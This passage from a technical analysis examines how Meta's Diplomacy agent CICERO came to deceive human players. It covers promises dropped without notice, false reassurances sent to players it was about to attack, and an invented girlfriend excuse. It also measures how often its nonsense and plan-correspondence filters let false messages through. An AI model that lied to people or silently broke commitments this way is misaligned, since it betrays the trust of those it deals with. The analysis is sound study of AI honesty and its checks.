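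Claims about other players have the same weakness. Under the first English plan, CICERO asks France for support while telling Germany that France will fall. Both messages fit the orders in the intent, but the prediction about France comes from neither the intent nor the planner's choice of move. Neither one supplies claims about life outside the game either, such as the girlfriend CICERO invented in a case that Park and colleagues report.

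Finally, an intent contains one action for each player and no conditions. Under the third English plan, CICERO offers France support into Belgium and adds, "otherwise I'll probably poke Hol", meaning a move against Holland. The support is in the plan, but the dialogue model added the alternative. Many threats and bargains are conditional in this way. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in a 2022 essay in Communications of the ACM, noted that CICERO manages without representing thoughts such as what Germany might agree to if threatened. It can write a threat, but the intent doesn't specify whether it would carry the threat out.

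An intent written in prose could include all of these things. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general-purpose language models on the game, has each model keep notes on its goals and relationships and state its intents for the turn, including the moves it has agreed to. But prose is harder to check. A program can compare CICERO's intent with its final orders line by line, but someone has to interpret "work closely with Italy" to decide whether a player has honoured it.

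### Hostile plans are unfamiliar input

The dialogue model is most reliable when its input resembles its training data, but the input often differed from that data when CICERO planned an attack and wrote to the victim. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people in adversarial situations may rarely communicate their plans honestly, so the model had few examples that paired a hostile plan with a message expressing it.

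Meta's labels contributed to the shortage. Meta labelled false promises with the friendly plans they expressed, so the model didn't learn to lie from them, but it also had fewer examples of how to write to someone it was about to attack. The remaining examples were mostly threats, ultimatums and occasional frank warnings, in which people were open about their plans to attack.

With so little to guide it, the model could err in two ways. It could follow the intent and reveal the attack, which is honest but may lose CICERO the advantage. Goff told Vice that this became more likely as CICERO became more truthful. Or the model could give more weight to a long, friendly conversation than to an unfamiliar plan, and write the reassuring message that usually comes next in such conversations. That message would be false, and it would go to the player with the most to lose from believing it.

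Bakhtin and colleagues say that hostile actions "sometimes" led to unfamiliar intents, but they don't report how often, or which of the two errors was more common. The 126 ratings don't separate hostile plans from friendly ones either. The overall error rate could be 7% even if errors were very rare between allies and much more common just before an attack.

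## Choosing the move, and why a promise could be dropped

CICERO's planner chooses a plan by comparing the likely results of different actions. It gives little weight to what CICERO has told other players, and it can repeat the comparison at any time until the turn ends. The dialogue model writes messages from whatever plan it receives, so CICERO may drop a promise when the plan changes.

### Why CICERO doesn't simply imitate people

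The planner starts from the anchor policy, which predicts what people would do given the conversation so far. If CICERO had simply played the action this policy rates most likely for its own country, it would have kept its promises about as often as people do, but other players could have manipulated it easily.

Brown and colleagues give an example with CICERO playing England. The imitation model gives a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway, which follows naturally from its opening. Russia would much rather see that army in Belgium, and writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the model now gives 85% to a convoy to Belgium. Brown and colleagues suggest that people seldom send such a message without a real agreement, so the model learned to treat the thanks as a sign that the army will go. Meta AI gives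 a similar example, in which a player gets the program to move a unit out of Paris by welcoming an agreement that was never made.

### Balancing score against human habits

Meta's remedy was a method called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It assumes that each player tries to get a high score but also tends to do what people usually do. Player *i* maximises:

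$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

Here *π*ᵢ is the player's policy, which gives a probability for each action, and *π*₋ᵢ represents everyone else's policies. The player's expected score is *u*ᵢ, and *τ*ᵢ is the anchor policy. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy is from the anchor policy. It is zero when the two match and grows as the player favours actions that people rarely choose. The anchor strength, *λ*, sets how much this distance matters.

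Each player's best policy depends on what the others do, so the planner works in rounds. In each round it calculates *Q*ᵢ(*a*), the average expected score of action *a* against the other players' choices in earlier rounds. It then gives each action a probability proportional to:

$$\tau_i(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The planner averages the result with the policies from earlier rounds and repeats the process. Jacob and colleagues proved that this converges to an equilibrium in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy, after counting the penalty for departing from the anchor policy.

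Suppose people in France's position attack England 10% of the time and otherwise leave it alone, and that attacking would raise France's expected score by 0.05. When *λ* is 0.3, piKL predicts a 12% chance of an attack. The chance rises to 37% when *λ* is 0.03, and an attack is almost certain when it is 0.003.

People differ in how readily they abandon the usual move for a better one. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) therefore replaced the single *λ* with a range of values, in a version called DiL-piKL. For CICERO, Meta used six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. The planner draws one for each player in every round. CICERO handles lies by other players in the same way. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that it predicts what a player will do from what people usually do after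 such a conversation and from whether the player would gain by doing something else. It doesn't try to classify the player's messages as true or false.

There is good evidence that this kind of planning predicts people's moves, although the tests didn't involve promises. In chess, Jacob and colleagues took a model that imitates players rated around 1900 and added a search that balances the same two aims. The search raised the model's accuracy at predicting those players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3% and made it play much better. In Diplomacy without conversation, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and won more.

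### A separate prediction for each player

A player with many units has too many possible actions to compare, so the planner first makes a short list for each player. It draws 30 actions from the anchor policy and adds 30 from a faster model that ignores the conversation. It then keeps the 35 that the anchor policy rates most likely. A betrayal that people would hardly ever commit in that situation may drop out before the planner has estimated how much the player would gain from it.

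CICERO then runs DiL-piKL with each of the other six players in turn, for 256 rounds each. To predict England's action, it uses only its own conversation with England, while the faster model fills in the moves of the remaining five players. Meta limited it to that one conversation because conversations are private. If CICERO and Germany are arranging an attack on England, CICERO has to assume that England doesn't know about it in order to predict England's moves accurately.

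A conversation can change CICERO's plan considerably, as an example from Bakhtin and colleagues shows. CICERO, playing France, offers to end its fight with England. If England agrees and offers to leave the English Channel, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, withdraws its own fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts an attack with about 90% probability and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. In a third version, England agrees only if CICERO also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

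Separate predictions also raise the expected score of breaking some promises. If CICERO has promised England to stay out of the Channel, the planner predicts England's moves from a friendly conversation, so it gives a higher probability to England sending its units elsewhere. Entering the Channel then has a higher expected score than it would without the promise. This effect is unplanned, because the planner compares actions and never considers making a promise in order to break it later.

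Finally, the planner combines the six predictions, allowing for agreements that CICERO can't see. For example, Germany may have promised to support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich, and independent predictions would often have Germany supporting one move while France made the other. So the planner samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions and gives more weight to those that fit together the way coordinated moves usually do.

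### The price of a broken promise

CICERO chooses its own action, *a*, by maximising:

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

Here *u*(*a*) is CICERO's expected score if it plays *a* against the other players' predicted moves, *τ*(*a*) is the anchor policy's probability for that action, and *λ* is 0.003. The logarithm is natural. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the second term is a penalty, which is larger for actions that people would be less likely to choose.

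Suppose the action CICERO has promised has an anchor probability of 0.6, and a betrayal has an anchor probability of 0.02. The promised action is 30 times as likely, so the consistency term gives it an advantage of 0.003 × ln 30, or about 0.010 of expected score. CICERO chooses the betrayal if its expected score is higher than the promised action's by more than that.

| Anchor probability of the promised action | Anchor probability of the betrayal | Ratio | Gain needed for a betrayal |
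|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 1,000 | 0.021 |

These probabilities are illustrative, but the slow growth of the price comes from the formula. Every tenfold increase in the ratio adds only 0.007.

These penalties are small compared with what a player can gain by capturing a centre late in the game. In the earlier example, where the game ends with players on 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres, the leader would gain 0.069 by taking one centre from the player with 8. To outweigh that gain, the promised action would have to be about ten billion times as likely as the betrayal. Even a player with 4 centres would gain 0.032 by taking one from the other player with 4, which is three times the penalty when the promised action is 30 times as likely as the betrayal. Gains are usually smaller earlier in the game, because the player may lose the captured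 centre again and its value is less certain.

Meta chose a small *λ* because Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the conversation to strongly influence CICERO's predictions of other players, while leaving CICERO free to depart from the human move when that move was poor. Brown and colleagues describe the consistency term as a preference that matters when several actions have similar predicted values. Brown explained through the MetaAI_Official account on Reddit that CICERO always tries to maximise its own score, with a penalty for deviating from human-like play. When every action has the same expected score, for instance because CICERO is certain to lose, it plays as a person might.

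CICERO thus predicts more consistency from other players than it shows itself. Three of the six *λ* values it uses to predict them are about 0.03 or higher. At 0.03, with the same 30-to-1 ratio, a betrayal must gain about 0.10 to become as likely as the promised action. At 0.3, it would have to gain more than all the points in the game. When predicting other players, the planner also assumes they are unsure how closely CICERO will follow the usual human move, so it draws CICERO's own *λ* from the same six values. But it uses 0.003 when choosing the action CICERO will play.

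Two adjustments could change the price. In DiL-piKL, the planner multiplies *λ* by a factor that depends on how uncertain the outcome is:

$$\frac{1}{0.05}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var} + 0.01^2}$$

*Var* is the variance of the player's estimated value over 100 simulated continuations of the turn. A standard deviation of 0.10 doubles *λ*, while a completely settled position reduces it to a fifth. The planner also multiplies *λ* by ten on the first turn of the game. If these adjustments applied to CICERO's own choice, the penalty of 0.010 would become 0.020 in the uncertain position, 0.002 in the settled one, and about 0.10 on a first turn with ordinary uncertainty.

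It isn't clear that they apply. Brown and colleagues describe them as part of DiL-piKL, and CICERO's final choice is a separate calculation with its own *λ*. However, Brown and colleagues say the first-turn increase was meant to affect the openings that CICERO "itself played" as well as those it predicted. That suggests it was harder for CICERO to drop a promise on the first turn, but how hard it was on later turns is uncertain.

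### The anchor policy is not a record of promises

None of the CICERO models that Brown and colleagues list keeps track of commitments. The anchor policy estimates what a person would do after a conversation like the one in the game, and a promise affects the choice of move only by changing that estimate.

People sometimes break their promises, and a good prediction has to allow for that. Meta trained the intent model on the truthful subset, but Brown and colleagues mention no such restriction for the model behind the anchor policy. If people in France's position often promise to stay out of the Channel and then enter it, the anchor policy will give that betrayal a fairly high probability. The penalty for breaking a promise is therefore smallest in the situations where people most often do so. In the first row of the table, where the ratio is 3, a gain of just over 0.003 is enough to outweigh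 the penalty.

The formula also compares complete actions, while most promises concern one or two units. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of keeping a promise about one fleet, split equally among ten actions that differ only in what the other units do, so each has a probability of 0.06. If the betrayal is a single action with a probability of 0.02, the ratio is 3, even though keeping the promise is 30 times as likely overall. The betrayal's probability may also be split among many actions, which would raise the ratio. The penalty for breaking a promise therefore depends partly on units that nobody discussed.

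Old promises can disappear from the calculation. According to MetaAI_Official, the model behind the anchor policy can take in only a limited amount of text, typically a few turns of conversation. If CICERO promises in 1902 to leave a border alone for the rest of the game, the model's input will no longer include that message by 1905, though it may still include later messages that mention the agreement.

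The anchor policy can also reflect promises that CICERO never made, as Russia's false thanks showed. Suppose that after the message, 5% of the probability remains on Norway and 85% is on Belgium. With *λ* at 0.003, the consistency term favours Belgium by about 0.0085, so CICERO still goes to Norway if that move's expected value is higher by more than 0.0085. Brown and colleagues say that planning eliminates the weakness, but the formula suggests that a false agreement could still decide between two moves of nearly equal value. It would not lead CICERO into a serious blunder, if the formula is a good guide.

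The small *λ* that makes it easy for CICERO to break its real promises also protects it from false claims that it agreed to something. A larger *λ* would bind CICERO more closely both to its real promises and to promises that other players pretended it had made.

CICERO still adjusted its orders to fit its conversations, though it coordinated less than human players did. Brown and colleagues compared the orders it played in the league with those it would have played at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted how often CICERO supported another player's move, or another player supported CICERO's, and the supported unit actually made the move. This happened 2.6 times per game with the final orders and about 2.1 times with the earlier ones. Human players averaged 3.5.

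### Why lost trust cost nothing

CICERO might also keep a promise because breaking it would put it at a disadvantage later. The planner could account for that disadvantage only if the expected score included it.

The expected score comes from a value function, a model that estimates each player's final score from a position. Meta trained it by having the program play against copies of itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Its inputs include the board and recent orders but no messages, because simulating conversations in all those games would have taken a huge amount of computation. The planner works out the position that would follow from the current turn's actions, then uses the value function to estimate the final scores from there.

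The value function does include some effects of negotiation, such as the possibility that other players will coordinate, because Meta based its training on how people move in games where they can talk. It also improved CICERO's play. In simulated games against six copies of the imitation program, CICERO averaged 32.0% with this value function and 25.8% with one trained only on human games.

It may even include some of the harm an attack brings on the attacker, because an attacked neighbour often fights back and recent orders show who attacked whom. On Reddit, Brown said that pure self-play had failed to anticipate human behaviour such as retaliation, and that human data helped with this.

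But if the board and recent orders are the same, the value function gives an attack the same estimate whether or not it breaks a promise. The estimate therefore includes no penalty for the trust lost by breaking the promise, beyond any for the attack itself.

A person who breaks a promise can lose a lot by it. If CICERO breaks a promise to England, England may refuse its next proposal, warn Russia about it, or give up a centre to another power out of spite. MetaAI_Official said the best players rarely lie because lying loses them trust. CICERO doesn't count that loss when it decides whether to attack. It responds only afterwards, when England's angry messages change the anchor policy on the next turn and the planner predicts less cooperation.

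The league hid players' usernames during games, so a broken promise was unlikely to affect CICERO's next game. Within a single game, though, a partner might be useful for several more game years, and CICERO's planning didn't account for this. That fits the finding in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that CICERO's communication was more transactional than that of top human players, who build alliances.

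### Replanning while the conversation continues

CICERO replanned after every message and played its latest plan. If a player suggested a move it hadn't considered, it would evaluate the idea and play it if it was good, according to MetaAI_Official. But a later conversation could also lead CICERO to drop a move it had promised, even if the promise had matched its plan when it was made.

In the fast league games, separate machines handled each conversation and CICERO's orders, which made it harder to keep the conversations consistent with the plan. Brown and colleagues say that the machines writing messages operated "wholly independently". Messages from other players did not interrupt them, because CICERO might never have finished a message with so many interruptions. To save more time, the machines reused a stored intent for several outgoing messages if nothing new had come in.

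The planner relies on random samples, so two machines could choose different actions from the same conversations when those actions were nearly equal in value. A message could then match the plan on the machine that generated it but not the orders CICERO played. Meta doesn't report whether this happened.

CICERO had no rule requiring it to write to the affected player when a new plan clearly contradicted an old promise. The message scheduler, the model that determined when CICERO wrote and to whom, did not receive the intents. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this could make CICERO write too little when only its plan showed a need to communicate. A message from one player also did not make the scheduler reconsider whether to write to another.

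The scheduler also had no information about how much time was left in a turn, because the training data did not record when turns began and ended. It often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or after it, so Meta used it only to decide whether CICERO should write at all. If so, CICERO sent the message after 15 seconds or the time it took to plan and write, whichever was longer. A change of plan near the end of a turn could therefore leave no time for a correction, even if something had prompted one.

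### A promise overtaken in four minutes

The earlier invented example of a dropped promise shows how these parts combine. CICERO plays France, and England asks about the fleet in Brest. The planner compares two actions that differ only in whether the fleet moves to the Mid-Atlantic or the English Channel.

| Time | Fleet's destination | Expected score | Anchor probability | Total after the consistency term |
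|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute one | Mid-Atlantic | 0.170 | 0.60 | 0.1685 |
| Minute one | English Channel | 0.176 | 0.02 | 0.1643 |
| Minute four | Mid-Atlantic | 0.168 | 0.50 | 0.1659 |
| Minute four | English Channel | 0.190 | 0.10 | 0.1831 |

In the first minute, entering the Channel would gain 0.006, but the penalty for departing from the expected move is 0.010. So the planner chooses the Mid-Atlantic, and CICERO tells England it will move there. The message matches the plan on every machine. England thanks CICERO and turns to its other conversations, and the scheduler predicts that a person would have nothing to add.

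In minute four, Germany proposes a joint attack on England, and the machine that updates the orders runs the planner again. With German help, the advantage of entering the Channel over sailing to the Mid-Atlantic rises to 0.022. The new conversation also changes the anchor policy, since people who receive such an offer often accept it. The policy now rates the Mid-Atlantic move 5 times as likely as the Channel move, down from 30 times, which lowers the penalty for breaking the promise from 0.010 to about 0.005.

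The planner also predicts that England will leave the Channel open, because England's conversation with CICERO is still friendly. CICERO accepts Germany's offer. The machine that handles England does nothing, because England hasn't written again and the scheduler has no information about the new plan. When the turn ends, the French fleet enters the Channel.

England might have learned more by asking again, though it had no reason to, since CICERO had already answered. The machine that handled the second question would have computed a new plan, and the dialogue model would have written its reply from an intent that included the attack.

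Meta's team would describe this as a change of mind. *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes a tweet to that effect by Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's makers, and objects that this standard of honesty is far too weak, because almost any series of contradictory statements can pass as sincere if a program can revise its intentions after every message. The essay compares two people who each agree to share a flat with someone and then get a job offer in another town. One tells the prospective flatmate immediately, while the other stays silent for weeks. Both have changed their minds, but only the one who spoke up immediately has treated the flatmate fairly.

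Under the formula, CICERO had no rule to keep its promises, only a small penalty for unusual moves. This is a simpler explanation than the essay's suggestion that CICERO exploited a loophole in its makers' rules. The comparison with the flatmates is more persuasive, because CICERO could have given notice of a change of plan. Meta had added a rule that made CICERO try to write to a player when its plan at the start of the turn included supporting that player or joining them in attacking a common opponent. Meta added no similar rule for a plan that CICERO had dropped.

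## Filtering out nonsense and messages that contradict the plan

Even with a true plan, the dialogue model sometimes wrote drafts that contradicted the plan, the board or something CICERO had written a few minutes earlier, so Meta put drafts through a series of automatic checks. When a draft failed, CICERO discarded it and tried another. The nonsense filter targeted mistakes in general, while the correspondence filter targeted drafts that conflicted with CICERO's planned action. The value filter blocked drafts likely to lower CICERO's expected score, and simpler rules blocked problems such as repetition and insults.

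CICERO sent roughly 130 messages a game, and Bakhtin and colleagues wanted few or none of them to contain mistakes. A single nonsensical message could make an ally lose trust in CICERO. It could also lead to more nonsense, because the dialogue model imitates the conversation so far, including CICERO's own messages.

### Mistakes that read like ordinary messages

Most of the nonsense was fluent. For *AutoReply* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), a paper written mostly by members of the CICERO team, experienced players read 5,885 messages that smaller dialogue models had written while playing against each other, and marked 12% as nonsense. In one, Germany tells England that it will move a fleet to the Helgoland Bight so that it can take Belgium, but that move would not help take Belgium. In another, Russia tells Italy that it should have taken Marseilles when it had the chance, though Italy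 already holds Marseilles. In others, England offers Germany support that no English unit can give, and Austria apologises for a web page that keeps sending duplicate messages, though Austria has sent none.

To find these mistakes, a reader needs to know the rules and the position of every unit, and often has to follow a long conversation. On average, each message in this collection came after about 140 earlier ones.

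Nonsense can mislead players even when it doesn't conceal a plan. If Germany relies on England's impossible offer of support, its attack fails just as it would if England had broken a promise.

### Making false examples

To train classifiers to distinguish sensible messages from faulty ones, Meta needed far more faulty messages than experts could label by hand. The team made them, mostly by altering messages that people had written to introduce faults.

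| Method | How Meta made the false example | Mistake it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | Replace a country or region with another, so that "Move to Paris this turn" becomes "Move to Picardy this turn" | Naming the wrong place or player |
| Missing context | Keep the message but delete one to three earlier messages from the conversation | Replies that don't follow from what came before |
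| Masked and refilled text | Hide half the words, in runs of one to three, and let a model fill the gaps without the board or the conversation | Plausible details that are wrong |
| Weak model | Let a model write a whole message from a short stretch of conversation, without the board | Messages that ignore the situation |
| Weak justifications | Let the weak model finish an opening such as "I moved to the English Channel because..." | Bad reasons |
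| Numbers | Mask and refill messages, using a model with extra training on messages that contain numbers | Miscounting units or centres by one or two |
| Negations | Do the same with messages that contain words like "can't" or "won't" | Getting a statement the wrong way round |

Meta deliberately used models with too little information. A model that has learned how players write but has no access to the board will complete "I'll support you into ..." with a real region, often the wrong one. The result resembles the dialogue model's own mistakes more closely than random words would.

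Not every altered message is wrong, since Picardy may be as good a destination as Paris. More importantly for honesty, the classifiers learned to separate human messages from ones Meta had altered, rather than true messages from false ones. Every human message counted as a good example, including the lies. If a player in the data lied to France about Germany's plans, the classifiers learned to accept that message.

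The classifiers could catch some false statements about moves. Twelve of the 16 received the intent, meaning the planned orders, along with the message. In a training example, the intent might have an army moving to Paris while the altered message mentions Picardy. A classifier can learn from many such pairs to flag messages whose details don't fit the orders. During play, it might then reject a draft that announced a different move from the one CICERO had planned. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

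### Sixteen classifiers, each with a veto

Each classifier was a language model that Meta trained first to write Diplomacy messages and then to estimate the probability that a message was nonsense. Eight learned from masked and refilled text. These eight differed in how much of the conversation, the past orders and the board they received, and in the random choices made during training. Three more learned from swapped names, and Meta trained one classifier with each of the other five methods.

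Each of the 16 classifiers had its own threshold, and a draft failed if any classifier gave it a probability of nonsense above that classifier's threshold. Meta set the thresholds by trying random combinations and comparing how much nonsense each one caught with how many messages it rejected.

Rejecting a draft whenever any classifier flags it catches more nonsense than a single classifier would, but it also includes every classifier's false alarms. In the league games, the classifier for swapped country names rejected 0.77% of drafts, and the strictest of the 16 rejected 19.71%. The average was about 11%, and together they rejected 52.78%. The individual rates add up to 182%, so a rejected draft had failed between three and four classifiers on average. If the classifiers had worked independently, they would have rejected about 86% of drafts, and CICERO would have struggled to write at all.

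### How much nonsense got through

Meta's published figures for the nonsense filter come from different sets of messages.

| Messages | Labelled as nonsense | Share of nonsense caught | Share of all messages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set, 1,448 messages | 348 | 90.2% | 63.19% |
| Evaluation set, 362 messages | 96 | 83% | Not reported |
| Drafts in the live games | Unknown | Unknown | 52.78% |

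Experts labelled the first two sets, which come from 11 games that CICERO played against people during development. The 90.2% overstates how well the filter worked, because Meta chose the thresholds to do well on those same messages. The 83% that Bakhtin and colleagues report in the main paper is more reliable, since it comes from messages kept out of the tuning. At that rate, the filter caught about 80 of the 96 nonsensical messages. The 52.78% is the share of live drafts that the filter rejected. Nobody labelled those drafts, so the figure doesn't measure how often the filter was right.

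On the tuning set, the filter rejected about 915 of the 1,448 messages. Of those rejected, about 314 were nonsense and about 601 were fine. So roughly two in three rejections were mistakes, and the filter discarded more than half of the sensible messages. This was tolerable because CICERO could write another draft. It needed an average of 2.72 drafts for each one that passed at the tuning set's rejection rate, and about 2.1 at the live rate.

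About 34 of the 533 messages that the filter accepted in the tuning set (6.4%) were nonsense, which would be about eight per game at 130 messages a game. The final version of CICERO may have done a little better. A later set of 1,457 messages, from ten league games before the finished agent entered, contained 15% nonsense, compared with 24% in the tuning set. If the filter caught 83% of the nonsense and rejected 53% of drafts overall, about 5% of the accepted messages would be nonsense, or about seven a game.

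These estimates are rough, and the other checks would have removed some of what remained. Even so, they don't support the claim in Meta's announcement that classifiers and other filters "ensure" dialogue that is sensible and consistent with the board and earlier messages. The main paper, by contrast, acknowledges that some messages still had such errors.

### The pull towards bland messages

A strict filter may reject most of the detailed messages and let the empty ones through, because a plan for five units can contain more mistakes than a message like "ok". CICERO would then write less nonsense but be of little use as an ally. It would also seem more honest than it was, because it would make few promises that it could break.

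Bakhtin and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring the median length of the surviving messages and counting how many mentioned something specific to the game, such as a fleet, a country or a number of centres. For comparison, they also tried a simpler filter that rejected a message if the dialogue model had assigned too low a probability to any word in it. When this filter was strict enough to catch most of the nonsense, it made the surviving messages shorter and less specific. This is probably because a region's name, even when correct, is harder to predict than the words of a polite reply.

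Most classifiers trained on masked and refilled text didn't have this problem. Classifiers of this type made up half the ensemble, and the final ensemble reduced the median message length by only 7.3%. Among messages of at least 30 characters, the reduction was 1.7%, so the filter wasn't systematically removing the longer ones. The classifiers for swapped names favoured less specific messages, but they rejected few drafts in live games.

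Length and vocabulary are only indirect measures of usefulness. "I think Austria has a strong fleet" mentions a country and a unit but commits CICERO to nothing. Neither measure would show whether the filter had replaced offers of support with remarks like this.

Meta also restricted short messages directly. CICERO could not send a message of fewer than 20 characters as its first to a player in a turn, or right after another message that short to the same player. Without this rule, one dull message tended to lead to another. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered drafts from the first 15 league games, the rule rejected 133, more than all the other simple rules combined.

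### The move to Venice

Bakhtin and colleagues report one failure from a test game in which CICERO played Austria and one of the paper's authors played Italy. CICERO asked whether Italy could move its army from Venice to Piedmont and bring another from Apulia into Venice. Italy answered that this was already the plan. Later CICERO wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy meant to hold there. Italy protested that CICERO had suggested the move, but agreed to hold in Venice. CICERO replied that all was well in that case.

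The nonsense filter might pass the second message because it names real places, it fits a conversation about Venice, and a person could well have written it to Italy in another game. The message is wrong because it conflicts with the earlier request. The only classifier for missing context was trained on replies whose immediate context Meta had deleted, and this reply's context was intact. Meta's recipes didn't include a player who proposes a move and then objects to it, although the altered negations come close.

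The contradiction may have started in the planner. CICERO recomputed its intent after every message, including the orders it proposed for Italy. If those orders first put the army in Venice and later didn't, both messages could have matched the plan at the time. Bakhtin and colleagues don't print the intents behind the exchange, so this is only one possible explanation, but it shows how messages that each match the current plan can contradict each other.

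Italy's protest suggests another way to detect this sort of error. Shi and colleagues had the dialogue model estimate how likely the other player was to answer a draft with something like "I don't understand". A high probability counted against the draft. This resembles the lie score that Meta used on its training data, which looked for turns likely to provoke accusations, but here the model predicts the complaint before the message is sent.

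The method worked moderately well. On 588 test messages, 70 of them nonsense, it caught 37% of the nonsense using 14 expert-written replies, and 20% of the messages it flagged were nonsense. Using 2,805 replies generated by an automatic search raised these figures to 51% and 29%. An ordinary trained classifier caught 73%, and 25% of its flags were correct. Most of the messages that each method flagged were fine, which suggests that the many false alarms in CICERO's filter came as much from the difficulty of the task as from the rule that any classifier could reject a draft. Bakhtin and colleagues' list of CICERO's models doesn't include the reply-based method.

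### An invented girlfriend

Players on webDiplomacy also chat about their time zones, their other games and problems with the website. The dialogue model learned to do the same, although CICERO has no time zone and no information about the website. To limit this, Meta's team read messages from games that CICERO had played against itself and marked the ones with invented facts. They then compiled a list of about 100 words and phrases to block, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". The list caught 10 of the 1,330 sampled drafts, or 0.8%.

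The filtering did not catch CICERO's best-known false message. While CICERO was playing France, Meta's computers failed for ten minutes. When the game resumed, another player asked where France had been, and CICERO answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's makers, posted the exchange on Twitter as a joke. Park and colleagues call the answer a bald-faced lie and suggest it may have helped CICERO by making it seem more human.

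CICERO's answer was false, and the player had no way to know that. The dialogue model most likely produced the excuse because people who disappear for ten minutes write things like that. It wasn't a planned deception, because the planner chose only orders.

None of the checks suited a message of this kind. The nonsense classifiers had little basis for flagging it because nothing on the board or in the conversation contradicted it. The correspondence filter didn't apply because the message had no bearing on any unit's orders. Only the list of phrases could have stopped it, and that list covered only phrases the team had thought to include. They had collected them from games between copies of CICERO, where a player was unlikely to have to explain an absence.

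Blocking the excuse would have left CICERO without a good answer, because the true explanation, that a company's servers had failed, would have revealed that a program was playing France. As long as Meta kept that secret from the other players, CICERO could stay honest about its absence only by avoiding the question.

Meta used a similar list to block insults, although very few drafts needed blocking. Standard filters for offensive language were unsuitable because "Let's attack France" is a normal message in Diplomacy. Meta instead extended an existing list of rude words with hostile phrases from the human games and insults the dialogue model produced when given openings like "He's such a...".

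### Comparing a draft with the planned action

The correspondence filter addressed honesty most directly. It tested what a message would lead an observer to expect of CICERO, while the nonsense classifiers checked whether the message looked like something a person would write in that situation.

Before sending a draft, CICERO used a model that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. It calculated the probability of its own planned action for the current turn, added the draft to the conversation as if it had already been sent, and calculated the probability again. In symbols, the change is:

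$$\Delta = P(a \mid x, m) - P(a \mid x)$$

Here *a* is CICERO's planned action, *x* is the board and the conversation so far, and *m* is the draft. CICERO rejected the draft if Δ was below −0.005, meaning that the draft made the planned action look less likely by more than half a percentage point.

The fleet in Brest can illustrate this, with invented probabilities. England asks what CICERO, as France, will do with it.

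| Planned action | Draft | Probability before | Probability after | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the Channel | The fleet will stay in Brest | 0.100 | 0.020 | −0.080 | Rejected |
| Sail to the Mid-Atlantic | Good luck this turn | 0.600 | 0.598 | −0.002 | Accepted |
| Sail to the Mid-Atlantic | I haven't really decided | 0.600 | 0.570 | −0.030 | Rejected |
| Enter the Channel | The fleet will stay in Brest | 0.004 | 0.001 | −0.003 | Accepted |

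The first row shows the filter working as intended. The draft in the third row is vague rather than false, but the filter also rejects it because it makes an agreed move look less certain.

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. The message is as false as in the first row, but the model already gave the attack such a low probability that it could fall only slightly. If the planned action's probability starts below 0.005, no message can reduce it by more than 0.005, so the filter can't reject anything. Bakhtin and colleagues describe their measure only in outline, but if it is a plain difference in probability, as the description suggests, the filter was weakest when CICERO planned something nobody would expect. A complete action also covers every unit a player has. With many units, the model divides the probability among many combinations, so even an ordinary plan may have a low probability.

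Human lying could also weaken the check. Bakhtin and colleagues don't make clear which of their models supplied the probabilities, but it was most likely the model behind the anchor policy, which probably learned from broken promises as well as kept ones. Given a common lie, such a model would only slightly lower the probability of the attack it concealed, so the filter would let through common lies more often than unusual ones.

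### Seven mismatches in 762 messages

Meta calibrated the correspondence filter on the 1,013 annotated messages from an early version of CICERO, of which 20 didn't match their intent. With the threshold at −0.005, the filter caught 65% of the 20 and also rejected 24% of the other messages, which gives roughly these numbers:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the intent | 13 | 7 | 20 |
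| Did not contradict it | 238 | 755 | 993 |
| Total | 251 | 762 | 1,013 |

The filter discarded about 18 acceptable messages for every mismatch it caught. The main paper describes the 24% as a share of all messages, but calculating it that way hardly changes the totals.

Bakhtin and colleagues also report an area under the ROC curve of 78%, which measures how well the check ranks messages across all thresholds. A randomly chosen message from the 20 mismatches had a 78% chance of lowering the probability of the planned action more than a randomly chosen message from the rest. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect check 100%, so this one was useful but far from reliable.

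Seven of the 762 accepted messages, or 0.9%, contradicted CICERO's plan. Meta says CICERO sent an average of 130 messages a game, so at that rate about one message per game would have contradicted the plan when CICERO sent it, or nearly 50 of the 5,277 messages in the league. Without the filter, the rate would have been 2%, or between two and three messages a game.

Seven observed mismatches are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every two games to about two and a half per game. Meta also chose the threshold using these same messages, which tends to make a filter seem more accurate than it will be on new ones.

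The figures also depend on how often drafts contradicted the plan, and the early agent's rate may not be a good guide. In the expert ratings of the finished dialogue model, 7% of unfiltered messages conflicted with the plan, though the positions were hand-picked. If 7% were the normal rate and the filter still caught 65%, more than four false messages a game would get past it, but the nonsense filter would have removed some of them.

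In the league games, the correspondence filter rejected 18.78% of drafts, compared with about 25% in the calibration set. The final CICERO may have followed its plans more closely than the early version, leaving fewer drafts to reject. The live drafts weren't labeled, so it is equally possible that the filter missed more drafts that contradicted the plan.

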